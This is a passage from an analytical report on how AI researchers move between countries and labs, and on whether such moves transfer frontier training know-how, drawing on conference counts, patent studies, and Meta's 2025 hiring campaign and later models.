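China's lead owes very little to recruiting foreigners. In Carnegie's data, 57% of researchers are China-educated and 69% of those work in China, so China-educated researchers in China make up about 39% of the total (0.57 × 0.69). That is nearly all of China's 41% share. Of the 5,903 China-educated researchers, 4,056 worked in China and 1,847 abroad. Only 118 people working in China had taken their first degree elsewhere.

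The same calculation for 2022 gives 26%, so this group's share grew by about 13 points in three years. Roughly half of the increase came from the larger China-educated share of authors, and the rest from more of them working in China. Carnegie attributes the second change to China's strong job market and tighter US visa rules, although a conference count can't show how much each contributed.

The US didn't necessarily lose researchers, either. The number of accepted papers more than doubled between 2022 and 2025. If the number of authors grew at the same rate, the number working in the US rose by about 60% and the number in China more than tripled.

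The 69% includes researchers who left China and returned. The Economist found that 28% of Chinese researchers with foreign graduate degrees had returned to China by 2025, up from 12% in 2019, and that 68% of all China-educated researchers worked in China. These figures imply that fewer than one in five of the China-educated researchers working in China had come back with a foreign graduate degree. The share is highest if everyone without a foreign graduate degree worked in China. In that case, 44% of China-educated researchers would need to have foreign graduate degrees to bring the overall figure down to 68%. If 28% of that group had returned, they would make up about 12% of all China-educated researchers, or 18% of those working in China. This estimate leaves out anyone who may have worked abroad without taking a degree there.

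The Economist's 28% rate is compatible with the 10 returnees in the follow-up because the two cover different groups. The Economist's figure includes people who went home straight after graduating and people who studied outside the US, while Sheehan and Zhuang began with researchers who were in the US in 2019. The higher rate does suggest that recent graduates may be more likely to leave than the researchers in the follow-up. The follow-up is therefore more useful to an employer worried about a senior researcher, while a government planning for future doctoral students needs figures for recent graduates.

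A small number of returnees can still matter. Of the ten in the follow-up, two took leadership roles at large technology firms and two founded companies. One of the founders is Yang Zhilin, whose company, Moonshot AI, makes the Kimi models. A headcount gives these leaders and founders the same weight as first-year doctoral students.

### Broader counts and migration indices

Counts that include less selective research tend to put China further ahead. Digital Science, a data firm, counts 51,000 active AI researchers in China and 14,000 in the US, 凤凰网 reports, a ratio of 3.6 to 1, compared with 1.2 to 1 in Carnegie's sample. Nearly half of the researchers it counts in China are students, compared with about 30% in the West. Digital Science's count helps estimate how many people could apply AI across an economy, but it is a poor guide to how many could lead a large training run.

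Country rankings also depend on which authors they count. MUFG's *The AI Weekly* (2026), a bank's newsletter, notes that The Economist's ranking uses the location of each paper's first author. On that measure, a paper with a first author in Beijing and nine coauthors in California counts as Chinese, whereas a count of all authors would credit most of it to the US.

Migration indices track moves between countries. Stanford University's AI Index, an annual report on the field, has published a net migration rate calculated by LinkedIn, the professional networking site. LinkedIn identifies members who list AI skills or AI jobs and checks whether their stated location has changed to another country. For each country, it subtracts departures from arrivals and divides the result by the country's total number of LinkedIn members.

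Unlike a conference count, LinkedIn's migration rate tracks moves over time. But most of the people it covers use AI or build products with it, and have never published at NeurIPS or trained a frontier model. Dividing by membership also favors small countries. A net gain of 300 people in a country with 1 million members gives a rate of 3 per 10,000, while a net gain of 6,000 in a country with 200 million members gives only 0.3. The second country ranks far lower despite gaining twenty times as many people. LinkedIn is a particularly weak source for China, where it shut its last local app in 2023. A high rate suggests that a country attracts many AI workers for its size, but is weak evidence of the know-how they bring.

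### The people missing from the author lists

The main weakness of all the conference counts is that most NeurIPS authors aren't on frontier training teams. Many of the papers cover theory or experiments on small models. Their authors may be excellent researchers who have never kept a large cluster running or decided how to handle a loss spike.

The reverse problem, that many members of frontier teams no longer publish, is probably worse. American labs have become secretive, as The Economist points out, while Chinese companies release more of their models openly and Chinese academics often need papers at top conferences to win promotion. These differences would raise China's share even if nobody moved.

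Changes in the ranking of institutions fit this explanation. In 2022 Google was first, and Microsoft and Meta were also in the top ten. By 2025 Google had fallen to seventh, and the other nine places were held by universities. Universities, particularly in China, probably published more while the companies held more back, since the companies are unlikely to have lost so many of their researchers during a hiring boom. The drop in publishing that Akcigit and colleagues found among academics who moved to industry is consistent with this.

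It wouldn't take many missing people to change the result. Carnegie's 6.4-point gap, applied to all 25,677 authors, is about 1,650 people, so the US would draw level if that many more researchers at American labs had published at the conference. Some Chinese companies also have staff who don't publish, so the true adjustment could be smaller or go the other way. Nobody outside the labs has the data to calculate it.

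Contributor lists come closer to identifying the people with frontier training skill, because some developers name everyone who worked on a model, including engineers who rarely write papers. The Economist examined 483 contributors to OpenAI's GPT-5 and found that 15%, or about 72 people, had at least one degree from a Chinese institution.

That 15% share is lower than the 35% of NeurIPS authors at American institutions who have a Chinese first degree, but the two figures aren't comparable. OpenAI's list includes marketing, design and leadership staff. If only half of the 483 were researchers and engineers, and all 72 people with Chinese degrees were among them, the share would be 30%. But the GPT-5 figure counts any Chinese degree, while the NeurIPS figure counts only first degrees, so a like-for-like GPT-5 figure could also be lower than 15%.

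When Meta announced the staff of its new "superintelligence lab" in June 2025, a leaked list put the share from China much higher, at half. Meta had picked this founding group itself, so it isn't a fair sample of the company, let alone of American AI. But it shows that China-educated researchers can be central to a particular team even where they are a small part of the wider workforce.

The Hoover Institution (2026) used DeepSeek's author lists to trace the careers of 356 people. Such lists are most useful when a lab publishes several over the years, because an analyst can then look for people who worked on one lab's model and later appear on another's. If the lists also give roles, the analyst can tell whether a person worked on pretraining or ran the launch.

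Even that gives only an incomplete list of moves. A company decides whom to credit and may leave names out to make its staff harder to poach. The list also misses anyone who has joined a rival but has not yet appeared in published credits. A name in two models' credits shows that one person worked on both, but not whether the second lab learned anything from the first.

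## Testing whether a move transferred capability

A researcher's move transferred capability if the new employer then trained a better model, or trained one sooner or more cheaply, than it would have without that person. A lab's improvement after hiring well-known people isn't enough to show this, because the lab was probably buying chips at the same time and most labs improve from year to year anyway. Economists who study patents and job moves have struggled with the same problem for decades, and their methods suggest a five-step test.

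1. Say what would have happened without the move. The simplest forecast extends the lab's earlier progress. *Faculty mobility reallocates research capacity within persistent institutional hierarchies* (2026) shows why this matters. Professors who changed universities published 1.2 to 1.8 more papers a year afterward than at the baseline. But their output was already rising before they left, and the estimated effect of the move itself was about zero.
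2. Date the move and the first comparable model. Release dates can mislead here. OpenAI finished pretraining GPT-4 about seven months before releasing it, according to Buck Shlegeris (2026), in *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?* A pretraining specialist who arrives three months before a release probably had little to do with the model, though a post-training specialist might have.
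3. Check for new money and computing power. If the lab tripled its computing power in the same year, that alone was worth about as much as a year of average progress in methods.
4. Look for traces of the old employer's methods. The best trace is an unpublished method that the new lab adopted only after the hire. Even this can mislead, because labs often find the same thing separately. People at OpenAI and Anthropic knew the Chinchilla scaling laws, which relate a model's best size to the amount of training data, before DeepMind published them in 2022.
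5. Compare with a similar lab that hired nobody from the leaders. If that lab improved just as fast from the same starting point, the hire made little difference.

Outsiders can usually date researchers' moves and labs' models, and can often estimate spending. They seldom see a lab's methods, and there may be no good lab to compare it with. Finding no trace of a transfer is also weak evidence against one, because knowledge of what failed leaves no trace.

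### What the patent studies found

Patents cite the earlier patents they build on, so researchers can use citations to trace how knowledge spreads. Almeida and Kogut (1999) did this for important semiconductor inventions and found that knowledge stayed local only in certain regions, particularly Silicon Valley. Those were regions where engineers often changed employers but seldom moved away. This pattern is consistent with job moves spreading knowledge, but it doesn't show how much a single move transfers, and engineers who live near each other can also share ideas without changing jobs.

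*Learning-by-Hiring* (Song, Almeida and Wu, 2003) followed engineers who left US firms for foreign ones. Moves abroad transferred knowledge about as well as moves within the US. In a regression, the new employer was more likely to build on the old employer's knowledge when it depended less on its own past research, when the engineer's expertise was far from what it already knew, and when the engineer worked outside its core technologies. The results don't give a single figure for how much hiring helps. If AI is similar, a lab that already pretrains well will gain less from another pretraining expert than a lab that is just starting. Size may matter too. *Markets for Inventors* (Palomeras and Melero, 2010) cites earlier work that found hiring transferred knowledge less effectively in larger startups.

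The same team also studied a case of national catch-up in *Mobility of Engineers and International Knowledge Transfer* (2003). They searched semiconductor patents for people who had patented first in the US and later in Korea or Taiwan. They found 78 probable matches and, after removing false ones, 28 engineers, who had filed 72 patents before moving and 82 afterward. The researchers compared each patent the engineers cited after moving with a similar one the engineers had not cited, and found that the engineers did build on the work of their former US employers. Interviews in both countries suggested that the engineers had played a significant role in catching up.

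But Korea and Taiwan went from no US semiconductor patents in 1983 to 653 in 1997 alone. The 82 patents are a small part of that growth, so most of the engineers' influence, if it was large, must have come through their colleagues. Citations to a former employer can't establish this, because an engineer who continues an old line of work will also cite that employer.

Singh and Agrawal (2011), in *Recruiting for Ideas*, separated the recruit's own work from what the rest of the firm learned. Their 2010 working paper details the method. They took nearly 4,000 US patents from the 1980s whose inventors later changed firms, and matched each with a patent from the same year and technology class whose inventor stayed at the same firm. Then they counted how often the hiring firm cited each patent before and after the move.

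Before the move, the hiring firms were already citing their future recruits' patents almost three times as often as the matched patents. Firms recruit people whose work they find useful, so a comparison made only after the move would have overstated its effect, at 484%. After subtracting the earlier difference, Singh and Agrawal estimated that hiring an inventor increased the firm's use of that person's earlier ideas by 202%. The published version gives 219%. The underlying citation rates were low, rising on average from one citation a year for every 71 patents to one for every 25.

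Almost half of the increase came from the recruits citing their own earlier patents. Another fifth or so came from people who had worked with them on patents, and only about a third from everyone else at the firm. Eight years after arriving, recruits still accounted for more than a third of the firm's citations to their old work. So a firm that hires someone for an idea may keep depending on that person to use it, and could lose much of the benefit if they leave.

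Singh and Agrawal are cautious about concluding that hiring an inventor caused a firm to use the inventor's ideas, because a firm might hire an inventor just as it enters a new field and would then have used the ideas anyway. When Singh and Agrawal matched the patents more closely, citations did not rise before the move, which makes this explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out. Their dates for the moves are also rough, because a patent shows where an inventor worked when it was filed, not when the inventor changed jobs.

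Ideas may spread faster inside an AI lab than the patent results suggest. Once a newcomer adds a better training method to the shared code, everyone who starts a run can benefit from it, even without understanding it. The newcomer's judgment about which experiments to run is more like the patent case, since colleagues may need years to learn it.

### Studies of AI hiring in 2025 and 2026

Three recent studies apply parts of this test to AI workers, using job histories from online profiles. They cover public companies in general, most of which use AI rather than train frontier models, and they measure sales, productivity or market value.

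Wang, Feng and Sun (2025), in *AI Spillover is Different*, followed hiring at 3,502 US companies from 2010 to 2023. For each company, they measured the share of AI workers at the firms it hired its AI staff from. Doubling that share was associated with roughly a third of one percent more sales from the same labor, capital and materials. The gain is small, but AI workers were only about 0.2% of the workforce. The study compares different companies in the same industry, and better companies may hire from better places. To address this, the researchers used differences in how strictly US states enforce non-compete agreements, which affect who can move but not how good the hiring company is. They found an effect in the same direction.

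Wang and colleagues also conclude that the benefit comes mainly from hiring from "flat" organizations, those with few levels of management. This conclusion is less convincing because their measure of flatness, the number of employees divided by the number of levels, mostly captures company size. They count at most 12 levels, so a company with 100,000 employees always scores above 8,000, while one with 1,000 can't score above 1,000. The result may mean only that people from large companies are more useful hires.

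*Elite Talent and Firm Productivity in the Age of AI* (Baviskar, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a preliminary paper, reports larger gains. It identifies about 2,000 of the most influential AI scientists and tracks some 22,000 of their former students and postdoctoral researchers who took jobs in the US. Companies that hired them became 8% to 13% more productive, and the effect grew over time. However, the paper's strongest causal evidence concerns what happens after a company starts patenting AI inventions, not after it hires one of these researchers. The researchers also bring knowledge from universities, much of it published, whereas the claim about frontier labs is that people bring secrets and skill from a competitor.

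*Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a full before-and-after test. The researchers mapped moves by AI workers between listed companies from 2010 to 2022 and scored each company higher if it attracted people from companies that were themselves attractive. They then matched each of 136 companies whose position jumped between 2013 and 2019 with a company in the same industry and region that had followed a similar path without a jump. The companies that jumped became about 10% more valuable than their matches, with a plausible range of 1% to 21%.

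This study has a comparison group and clear dates, but its companies don't pass the check for new money. Those that jumped also employed more AI staff and had higher revenue, and those that reported research spending increased it. Li and colleagues acknowledge that better business prospects could attract both workers and investors, and that financial results don't directly measure knowledge transfer. Investors might also have valued a company more highly for hiring AI staff, before those people had produced anything.

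### Anthropic, Mistral and xAI

Labs founded by people who left other labs are the most popular evidence for the claim. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) maps the people and organizations behind large language models, and concludes that the lineage of nearly every significant frontier model runs through OpenAI, which drew much of its own talent from Google Brain, a research team at Google. Three of the best-known cases look like this:

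| Lab | Founded | Founders' earlier work | First public model | First competitive model | Money raised |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | Early 2021 | OpenAI, including work on GPT-3 and scaling laws | Claude, March 2023 (about 2 years) | Claude 3 Opus, March 2024 (about 3 years), level with GPT-4 | $704 million by April 2022, then billions from Amazon and Google |
| Mistral | April 2023 | Meta's first Llama model and DeepMind's Chinchilla | Mistral 7B, September 2023 (5 months) | Mixtral, December 2023 (8 months), level with GPT-3.5 but not GPT-4 | €105 million in June 2023, €385 million in December 2023 |
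| xAI | March 2023 | Google, DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft and the University of Toronto | Grok-1, November 2023 (8 months) | Grok 3, February 2025 (about 2 years), level with the leaders | About $135 million by December 2023, then $12 billion in 2024 |

The dates fit the claim. Mistral is the most striking case, since five months leaves little time to learn how to train a model from scratch, and its founders had recently done very similar work. Anthropic was also faster than its release date suggests, because it finished training the first Claude in the summer of 2022 but held it back for more safety testing.

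The traces are less helpful because the founders' best-known methods were already public. OpenAI researchers who later founded Anthropic had published their scaling laws in 2020, and the Chinchilla and Llama papers came out before Mistral existed. Mistral's speed is therefore good evidence that experience helps people apply published methods quickly, but much weaker evidence that its founders carried secrets.

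Money is a plausible rival explanation, particularly for xAI. Grok-1 was behind GPT-4, and xAI caught up with the leaders only after raising $12 billion and building a cluster of more than 100,000 graphics processors. But money and people are hard to separate. Investors gave Mistral €105 million before it had a product, largely because of who its founders were, so the founders caused the lab's success in that sense even if a different team with the same money could have trained the same model. Whether founders bring know-how or attract money doesn't matter for predicting which startups will succeed, but it matters to a government trying to stop know-how from spreading, which might do better to restrict chips.

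The comparison is the weakest part. People remember these labs because they succeeded. Former OpenAI and Google researchers founded Adept in 2022. It raised more than $400 million but never released a leading general model, and Amazon hired many of its staff in 2024. A lineage map includes failed labs like Adept only if someone thinks to add them. *Pathways to AGI* also shows investments and research collaborations as links, so a connection on its map doesn't necessarily mean that anyone changed jobs. In a field this small, most labs will have some link to OpenAI or Google, whether or not it helped them.

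A fair comparison would need a lab that had similar funding and chips but whose staff had never worked for a leading lab. No American lab of that kind is well known, perhaps because investors wouldn't fund one. DeepSeek is the nearest candidate, since many of its researchers had never worked outside China.

### What a lead of a few months is worth

When there is evidence of a transfer, a rough calculation can put a size on it. If better methods raise effective compute threefold a year, as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues estimate, and a newcomer's knowledge puts a lab *m* months ahead of where it would otherwise be, that knowledge multiplies the lab's effective compute by:

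3^(*m*/12)

Finding *m* is the hard part. One of the few published estimates comes from Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety organization Redwood Research. He compared working at a frontier company with seeing early what he would otherwise learn later. His median guess was that the job would be worth about as much as seeing 2.5 months ahead, and the company staff he asked gave a similar figure.

A lead of 2.5 months multiplies training efficiency by 3^(2.5/12), or about 1.26. The lab could reach the same performance with a fifth less computing power, so a $1 billion training run would cost about $800 million. A six-month lead multiplies efficiency by 1.73 and would cut the cost to about $580 million. But computing power for frontier training grows about fivefold a year, which by itself matches the first gain in less than two months and the second in about four.

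The 2.5-month figure only illustrates the method. Shlegeris was asking about information that helps make AI safe, and he ranked algorithms and architecture as the least important kind of inside knowledge for that purpose. He also talks regularly to people at the companies and hears industry rumors. A lab in another country with fewer contacts might gain much more from an insider, especially one who knows how to train models. But people who leave a company lose their continuing access and take only what they knew on their last day. If the average secret lasts 2.5 months, someone who takes three months off between jobs will bring little except skill.

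The estimate should also exclude the progress the lab would have made without the hires. Suppose a lab is nine months behind the leaders, hires several of their researchers, and a year later is only three months behind. The six months it gained seem to be worth a factor of 1.73. If a similar lab that hired nobody went from nine months behind to five over the same year, the hires can account for only two months of the first lab's gain, which is worth a factor of 3^(2/12), or about 1.20. Even this smaller estimate assumes that the two labs added computing power at the same rate.

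### How much open-weight models leave for people to explain

Open-weight models give a rough idea of how far a lab can get without being one of the secretive leaders. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka used benchmark scores from Artificial Analysis, an independent tester, to calculate that the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models on December 3. If better methods explained their usual share of that gap, they would multiply effective compute by 3^(3/12), or about 1.32. Total effective compute grows about fifteenfold a year, or about twofold in three months. If the closed labs used more than twice as much computing power as Moonshot, that alone could explain the gap, in which case Moonshot's methods would be about as good as theirs.

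The small gap between Moonshot's benchmark scores and the leaders' scores limits how much more Moonshot could gain on those tests by hiring the leaders' staff, but it doesn't show how much people have already contributed. Moonshot could draw on papers, other labs' models, its own discoveries and whatever its staff learned in earlier jobs, and benchmark scores can't separate these sources. A small gap could mean that people carry little know-how, or that they have already carried most of it.

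Distillation makes the gap harder to measure because it lets a lab match many of a stronger model's abilities without knowing how the developer produced them. Shlegeris thinks open-weight developers have probably done a lot of this, in which case their methods are further behind than their scores. If distillation hides another three months, the gap in methods is six months, or a factor of 1.73, and a hire could be valuable even though the lab's scores look nearly level. But the lab would close part of that gap anyway through papers and rediscovery. If it would have found half of the missing methods by the time the hire was fully productive, the hire would save three months, and the gain would be back to 1.32.

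Better evidence could come if the leading labs made distillation much harder. If open-weight models then quickly fell further behind, they had probably relied heavily on copied outputs. If the gap stayed the same, the open-weight labs must have good methods of their own, and it would be worth checking whether those with the most former employees of the leading labs kept up best.

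## Hiring researchers one by one from rival labs

A lab that wants a rival's know-how can try to hire the people who have it. Meta made the largest attempt so far in the summer of 2025, and by the autumn of 2026 its models were close to the best available. It is hard to say how much the recruits contributed to this, partly because signing a new hire is only an early step in getting any use out of them.

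### From the first approach to the first experiment

The employer first chooses whom to approach. Mealha (2026), a journalist, estimates in *Million-dollar salaries, billion-dollar stakes* that perhaps a few hundred people can build frontier systems at scale. Finding them is difficult because the labs employ many more people. Nolan (2026), in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, reports that Zeki Data, a British data company, found 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering roles at ten companies. Author lists seldom show who made the important decisions. Recent recruits often know this about their former colleagues, so one hire can help a lab choose the next.

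An offer usually combines salary, a signing bonus and stock, and may also make up for stock that the recruit forfeits by leaving. Researchers also care about access to computing power, influence over what the lab builds and freedom to follow a preferred technical approach, according to Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026). Some want to use their bargaining power now because they expect AI to take over more of their work. A lab's record also matters. Meta's weak results in generative AI made some candidates hesitate, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025).

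Once hired, a researcher may generally use their skill and general knowledge of the field, but not the old employer's code, documents or trade secrets. Remembering a secret rather than copying it doesn't usually make it legal to use. A researcher can therefore bring good judgment about experiments, but probably not an unpublished fix for unstable training, even though it might help the new employer within days. The rule is hard to enforce because a recruit can advise against an experiment without saying that their last employer tried it and failed.

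The recruit then needs enough computing power to test ideas, the authority to change the lab's plans, colleagues who can carry out those changes, and code that works. Meta had to build some of this as the recruits arrived. The Decoder reports that Meta spent nine months overhauling the pretraining software used for its first model after the hiring.

### What Meta bought in 2025

Meta began hiring after its Llama 4 models disappointed in April 2025. In June it paid $14.3 billion for a stake in the data company Scale AI, whose chief executive, Alexandr Wang, joined Meta to lead a new division, Meta Superintelligence Labs. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, reportedly kept a "literal list" of researchers to pursue (Lutz, 2025).

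That summer Meta hired at least 16 scientists and engineers from rival companies, 10 of them from OpenAI, according to *Meta Lures Talent With Sky-High Pay*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. The OpenAI recruits included Shengjia Zhao, one of the creators of ChatGPT, and Lucas Beyer, a computer vision researcher. Google lost Jack Rae, a technical lead for pretraining, along with a speech-recognition specialist and a researcher on its Gemini models. Others came from Anthropic and Apple. The total is a minimum because it covers only hires the press had found by then. By April 2026, Meta had also hired five founding members of the startup Thinking Machines Lab.

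The reported pay is less certain than the names. eMarketer cites Wired magazine's figures of up to $300 million over four years, but *Meta Lures Talent With Sky-High Pay* notes that none of the 16 received an offer that large. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said Meta had offered signing bonuses of up to $100 million, but he was trying to keep his own staff at the time. None of the contracts is public. The packages also depend partly on stock prices and how long the recruit stays, so a recruit can receive far less than the headline figure.

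The most famous pay figure, $1.5 billion for Thinking Machines co-founder Andrew Tulloch, is probably not what Meta paid. The Next Web's *Meta has hired five founding members of Mira Murati's Thinking Machines Lab* (2026) reports that he received a package worth that much over six years. But the Wall Street Journal, as relayed in 凤凰网科技's *曾获扎克伯格15亿美元offer，这位明星AI研究员宣布离开Meta* (2026), reported that he turned down an offer that could have reached $1.5 billion with top bonuses and strong stock performance. He joined Meta a few months later for an undisclosed amount and left after less than a year.

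Even the highest figures are small compared with Meta's other spending. If each of the 16 recruits had received $300 million over four years, together they would have cost $1.2 billion a year, or about 1% of the $115 billion to $135 billion that Meta planned to invest in 2026, mostly in AI infrastructure. If the recruits made that investment 1% more productive, the gain would roughly cover their pay. So the offers could make sense for Meta even if each person was unlikely to make a large difference. A startup with one small cluster couldn't justify the same pay.

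Some of the recruits soon left. By late August 2025, Ethan Knight had left the core model team, and Avi Verma and Rishabh Agarwal had reportedly never started there, according to *What’s really happening with the hires at Meta Superintelligence Labs* (2025), a summary of reporting by The Verge. Meta had also paused most hiring for the division. Ruoming Pang, whom Meta had recruited from Apple in July 2025 for a reported $200 million, moved to OpenAI in February 2026. Nobody outside Meta seems to have published a full count of who stayed.

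### How Meta's next models ranked

Muse Spark, the first model from the new division, came out in April 2026. *Muse Spark* (2026), by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, gave the model 52 points on the firm's Intelligence Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks, and ranked it behind only the best models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. Llama 4 Maverick had scored 18 at its release a year earlier, according to The Decoder. Meta released updates through the summer, then a larger model, Muse Wonder Full, in October.

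Artificial Analysis changed its index several times that year, so the scores in the table are comparable only within a row. On the index it used in August, for instance, the April model scored 43 rather than 52.

| Month (2026) | Meta's model | Meta's score | Best OpenAI score | Best Anthropic score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| April | Muse Spark | 52 | higher than Meta's | higher than Meta's |
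| August | Muse Spark 1.2 | 54 | 59 | 61 |
| September | Muse Spark 1.3 | 61 | 61 | 66 |
| October | Muse Wonder Full | 56 | 53 | 58 |

The last three rows come from Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.2* (2026) and *Muse Spark 1.3* (2026), and Chen's *Meta Muse Wonder Full Ties Claude Sonnet 5.5 on AI* (2026). The September figure is for the publicly available version, while a version in limited preview scored 62.

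So Meta went from far behind to roughly level with OpenAI, which had lost more people to Meta than any other lab had. But losing staff didn't obviously hurt the other labs. Anthropic was ahead of Meta in all four months, and Google, which had lost at least three people to Meta in 2025, was still ahead of it in April. A lab that loses a researcher still has the code, the records and the colleagues who know the same methods, so a competitor can gain know-how without the lab losing much of it.

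### Did the recruits make the difference?

The best evidence that the new hires brought know-how with them is Meta's history. Meta had already spent heavily on Llama, so money alone hadn't been enough. The dates also fit, since a team that arrived in mid-2025 and overhauled the pretraining software would have produced its first model at about the time Muse Spark came out.

Llama 4 is a flattering baseline, though, because it was an unusually bad result for a company that had trained respected models before, and Meta might have recovered with its existing staff. Meta also had much more computing power by 2026. It reports in *Muse Wonder* (2026) that it trained the October models at Prometheus, a data center that draws about a gigawatt of power, and attributes their better performance on unfamiliar tasks to larger, stronger base models. Muse Wonder therefore fails the check for new money and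 computing power, and no public evidence links any of its methods to a particular recruit's old employer.

The Chinese company Moonshot has had low staff turnover and never ran a hiring campaign on the scale of Meta's. But on Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Leaderboard*, which tests work tasks, its Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 1,856 and Meta's Muse Wonder Full scored 1,857, each with a margin of error of more than 20 points. Moonshot may have relied on distillation more than Meta did, but its result shows that a lab could reach this level without paying hundreds of millions of dollars for individual researchers.

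If the recruits did matter, it was probably more because of their skill than the secrets they remembered. Those secrets would soon have been out of date, since at RAND's rate of a threefold efficiency gain per year, training methods would have become about 3.6 times as efficient between July 2025 and September 2026.

Meta's hiring is also a weaker test of recruiting one by one than it seems. Ten of the 16 recruits came from the same company, so many of them probably already knew how to work together, and stock analysts who moved with teammates did much better than those who moved alone. Meta's results suggest that a rich company with a very large cluster can catch up within about fifteen months if it hires many experienced people at once, but they provide little evidence about what a lab gains from one recruit.

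### People who moved in 2026, some of them twice

Thinking Machines, which former OpenAI chief technology officer Mira Murati founded, lost most of its founding team. By The Next Web's count in April 2026, five founding members had gone to Meta, three had returned to OpenAI and one had joined xAI. Fortune (2026) points out that new labs can't match the large companies' pay for many employees, even after raising very large sums. Thinking Machines had raised $2 billion. It continued to release models after the departures.

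Several of these people didn't stay long in their next job either:

- Luke Metz left OpenAI for Thinking Machines in 2024, returned to OpenAI in January 2026 and joined Meta in August, as Fried (2026), in *Meta hires OpenAI veteran Luke Metz*, reports.
- Barret Zoph also returned to OpenAI in January, and left for Google in August.
- Tulloch had worked at Meta for 11 years before OpenAI and Thinking Machines. He left Meta again in September 2026 for Anthropic, where he was to work on making training and inference (the running of a finished model) more efficient, according to InternetUA's *Зірковий дослідник ШІ залишає Meta та переходить до Anthropic* (2026).
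- Lilian Weng, another co-founder, left in July and was reportedly rejoining OpenAI.

Someone who returns to a former employer probably becomes useful sooner than a stranger would, because they already know some of the people and tools. They also bring back what they learned elsewhere. Repeated moves like these should make the leading labs' methods more alike, so the next recruit would bring less that is new.

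Google DeepMind lost the best-known people. In June 2026 John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for the protein-structure system AlphaFold, left for Anthropic, and his AlphaFold colleagues Jonas Adler and Alexander Pritzel soon followed. The same month Noam Shazeer, a co-lead of Gemini, left for OpenAI. In August Jeff Dean, the chief scientist, left with three other senior researchers to found a startup. But fame is a poor guide to what know-how such moves transfer, since the best-known work of the three AlphaFold researchers wasn't on training large language models.

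Zeki's data also covers less famous people. Of the researchers and engineers who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. DeepMind probably did not end up with fewer specialists in language and multimodal models, though it may have lost experience. Nolan reports a net loss because these specialists made up 19.2% of leavers but only 15.6% of joiners. But DeepMind was hiring about two people for each one who left, so for every 100 leavers it lost about 19 of these specialists and gained about 31.

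Lists of individual moves compiled by AI tools are much less reliable. Keenable, a search company, published several in August and September 2026, all starting in January 2025. *OpenAI and Meta account for half of the identified frontier-lab researcher moves* (2026) found 21 moves, *57 researchers changed frontier labs since 2025* (2026) found 57, and *Meta was the central clearinghouse in the frontier-lab talent market* (2026) found 68. The 57 include moves to new startups and the 68 include technical leaders, but definitions don't explain all the differences, since one list has 4 people going from DeepMind to Meta and another has 13. The shortest list also counts Verma as moving from Meta to OpenAI, although he reportedly never started in Meta's core team. Because all the lists depend on press coverage, they miss most of the ordinary engineers who keep training runs going.

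### From ByteDance to Tencent

Chinese labs hire from each other in much the same way. ChinaTechNews' *Senior AI Talent Leaves China's Tech Giants in Wave of 100-Plus Moves* (2026) reports that nearly 70 specialists left Seed, ByteDance's foundation model team, within a year, and that roughly 30 of them joined Tencent. The original article, Tech星球's *字节腾讯阿里AI人才大迁徙* (2026), cites an earlier news report for the second figure and says only that nearly 30 joined "a certain large domestic company". That company is likely Tencent, since the article then gives examples of people who went there.

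The named recruits include Xiao Xuefeng, who led Seed's visual AI platform; Zhang Chi, an infrastructure specialist; and Feng Jiashi, who now leads a multimodal team at Tencent. Tech星球 judges that they filled gaps in Tencent's visual infrastructure and training engineering. This kind of know-how is held mostly by teams, so hiring thirty people from one team could transfer much of it, but hiring one person could not. A smaller group went to Alibaba to work on reinforcement learning and training infrastructure.

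Moves like these have spread skill between Chinese companies for years. When many firms rushed to build language models after 2022, recruiters first targeted staff at Baidu, which had started early, and many of them joined startups, ByteDance or Tencent. When some startups later gave up on training general models, their staff moved to ByteDance and Tencent too. Huang Wenhao, for example, led the training of the Yi models at the startup 01.AI, joined ByteDance's Seed team in August 2024 and had left by November 2026, perhaps to found a company, according to 凤凰网科技's *字节Seed模型评测负责人黄文灏离职，或转身创业* (2026). By then his main job was testing models rather than training them, so some of his training experience was two years old.

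Border controls can delay a method's first arrival in a country, but they can't do much about its spread afterward. Suppose a researcher brings one unpublished method to a company in Beijing and teaches it to ten colleagues, and three of them later leave for three different firms. Four companies now have the method, although only one person crossed a border. Stopping a second researcher who knows the same method would achieve very little.

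It is unclear how much know-how has spread this way. The reports rely heavily on recruiters, who benefit when the market looks busy, and none compares Tencent's models before and after the hires. Chinese labs also publish more than American ones, so some of these methods would have reached Tencent anyway. Moonshot and DeepSeek, the two startups with the strongest reputations for model training, have had few senior departures, so less of their know-how has leaked through job moves. Keeping people is expensive there too, though much cheaper than in California. Recruiters say an outside offer to a senior DeepSeek researcher now has to reach about 20 million yuan ($2.8 million) a year to be competitive.

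### How a hire fails

A hire can look successful in the press and still give the new employer very little. Four problems are common or likely, and each leaves different signs:

- **The recruit leaves too early.** The sign to look for is a stay shorter than one full cycle of training and release. Pang Tianyu, a senior researcher at Tencent, resigned less than nine months after joining. Length of stay can mislead, though. Tulloch spent only eleven months at Meta, but he delayed his exit until the company had launched its Muse assistant and a new family of models, according to Albergotti (2026), in *AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta*.
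- **New and existing teams compete.** This shows up as repeated reorganizations, duplicated work and departures among people who were there before. Meta had split its new division into four groups by August 2025, and Yann LeCun, its chief AI scientist for 12 years, left that November after the company asked him to report to Wang. Tencent merged its language and multimodal departments in July 2026. Within a month, Yicai Global's *Tencent Is Reshaping Hunyuan’s Multimodal AI Team, Source Says* (2026) reported that the role of Bo Liefeng, who had led the multimodal side and had joined the team only a year earlier, was likely to change.
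- **The recruit can't get enough computing power.** Outsiders will rarely see this. A manager can check how long the recruit's test runs wait for a place on the cluster, and how many they complete in the first three months. Without those runs, even an excellent researcher can only give advice.
- **The recruit's skills depend on the old employer's tools.** Such a person spends the first months rebuilding software they used to have, or recommends methods that worked there but fail on the new cluster. If their results improve once former teammates arrive, the lab hired one person for something only the team could do.

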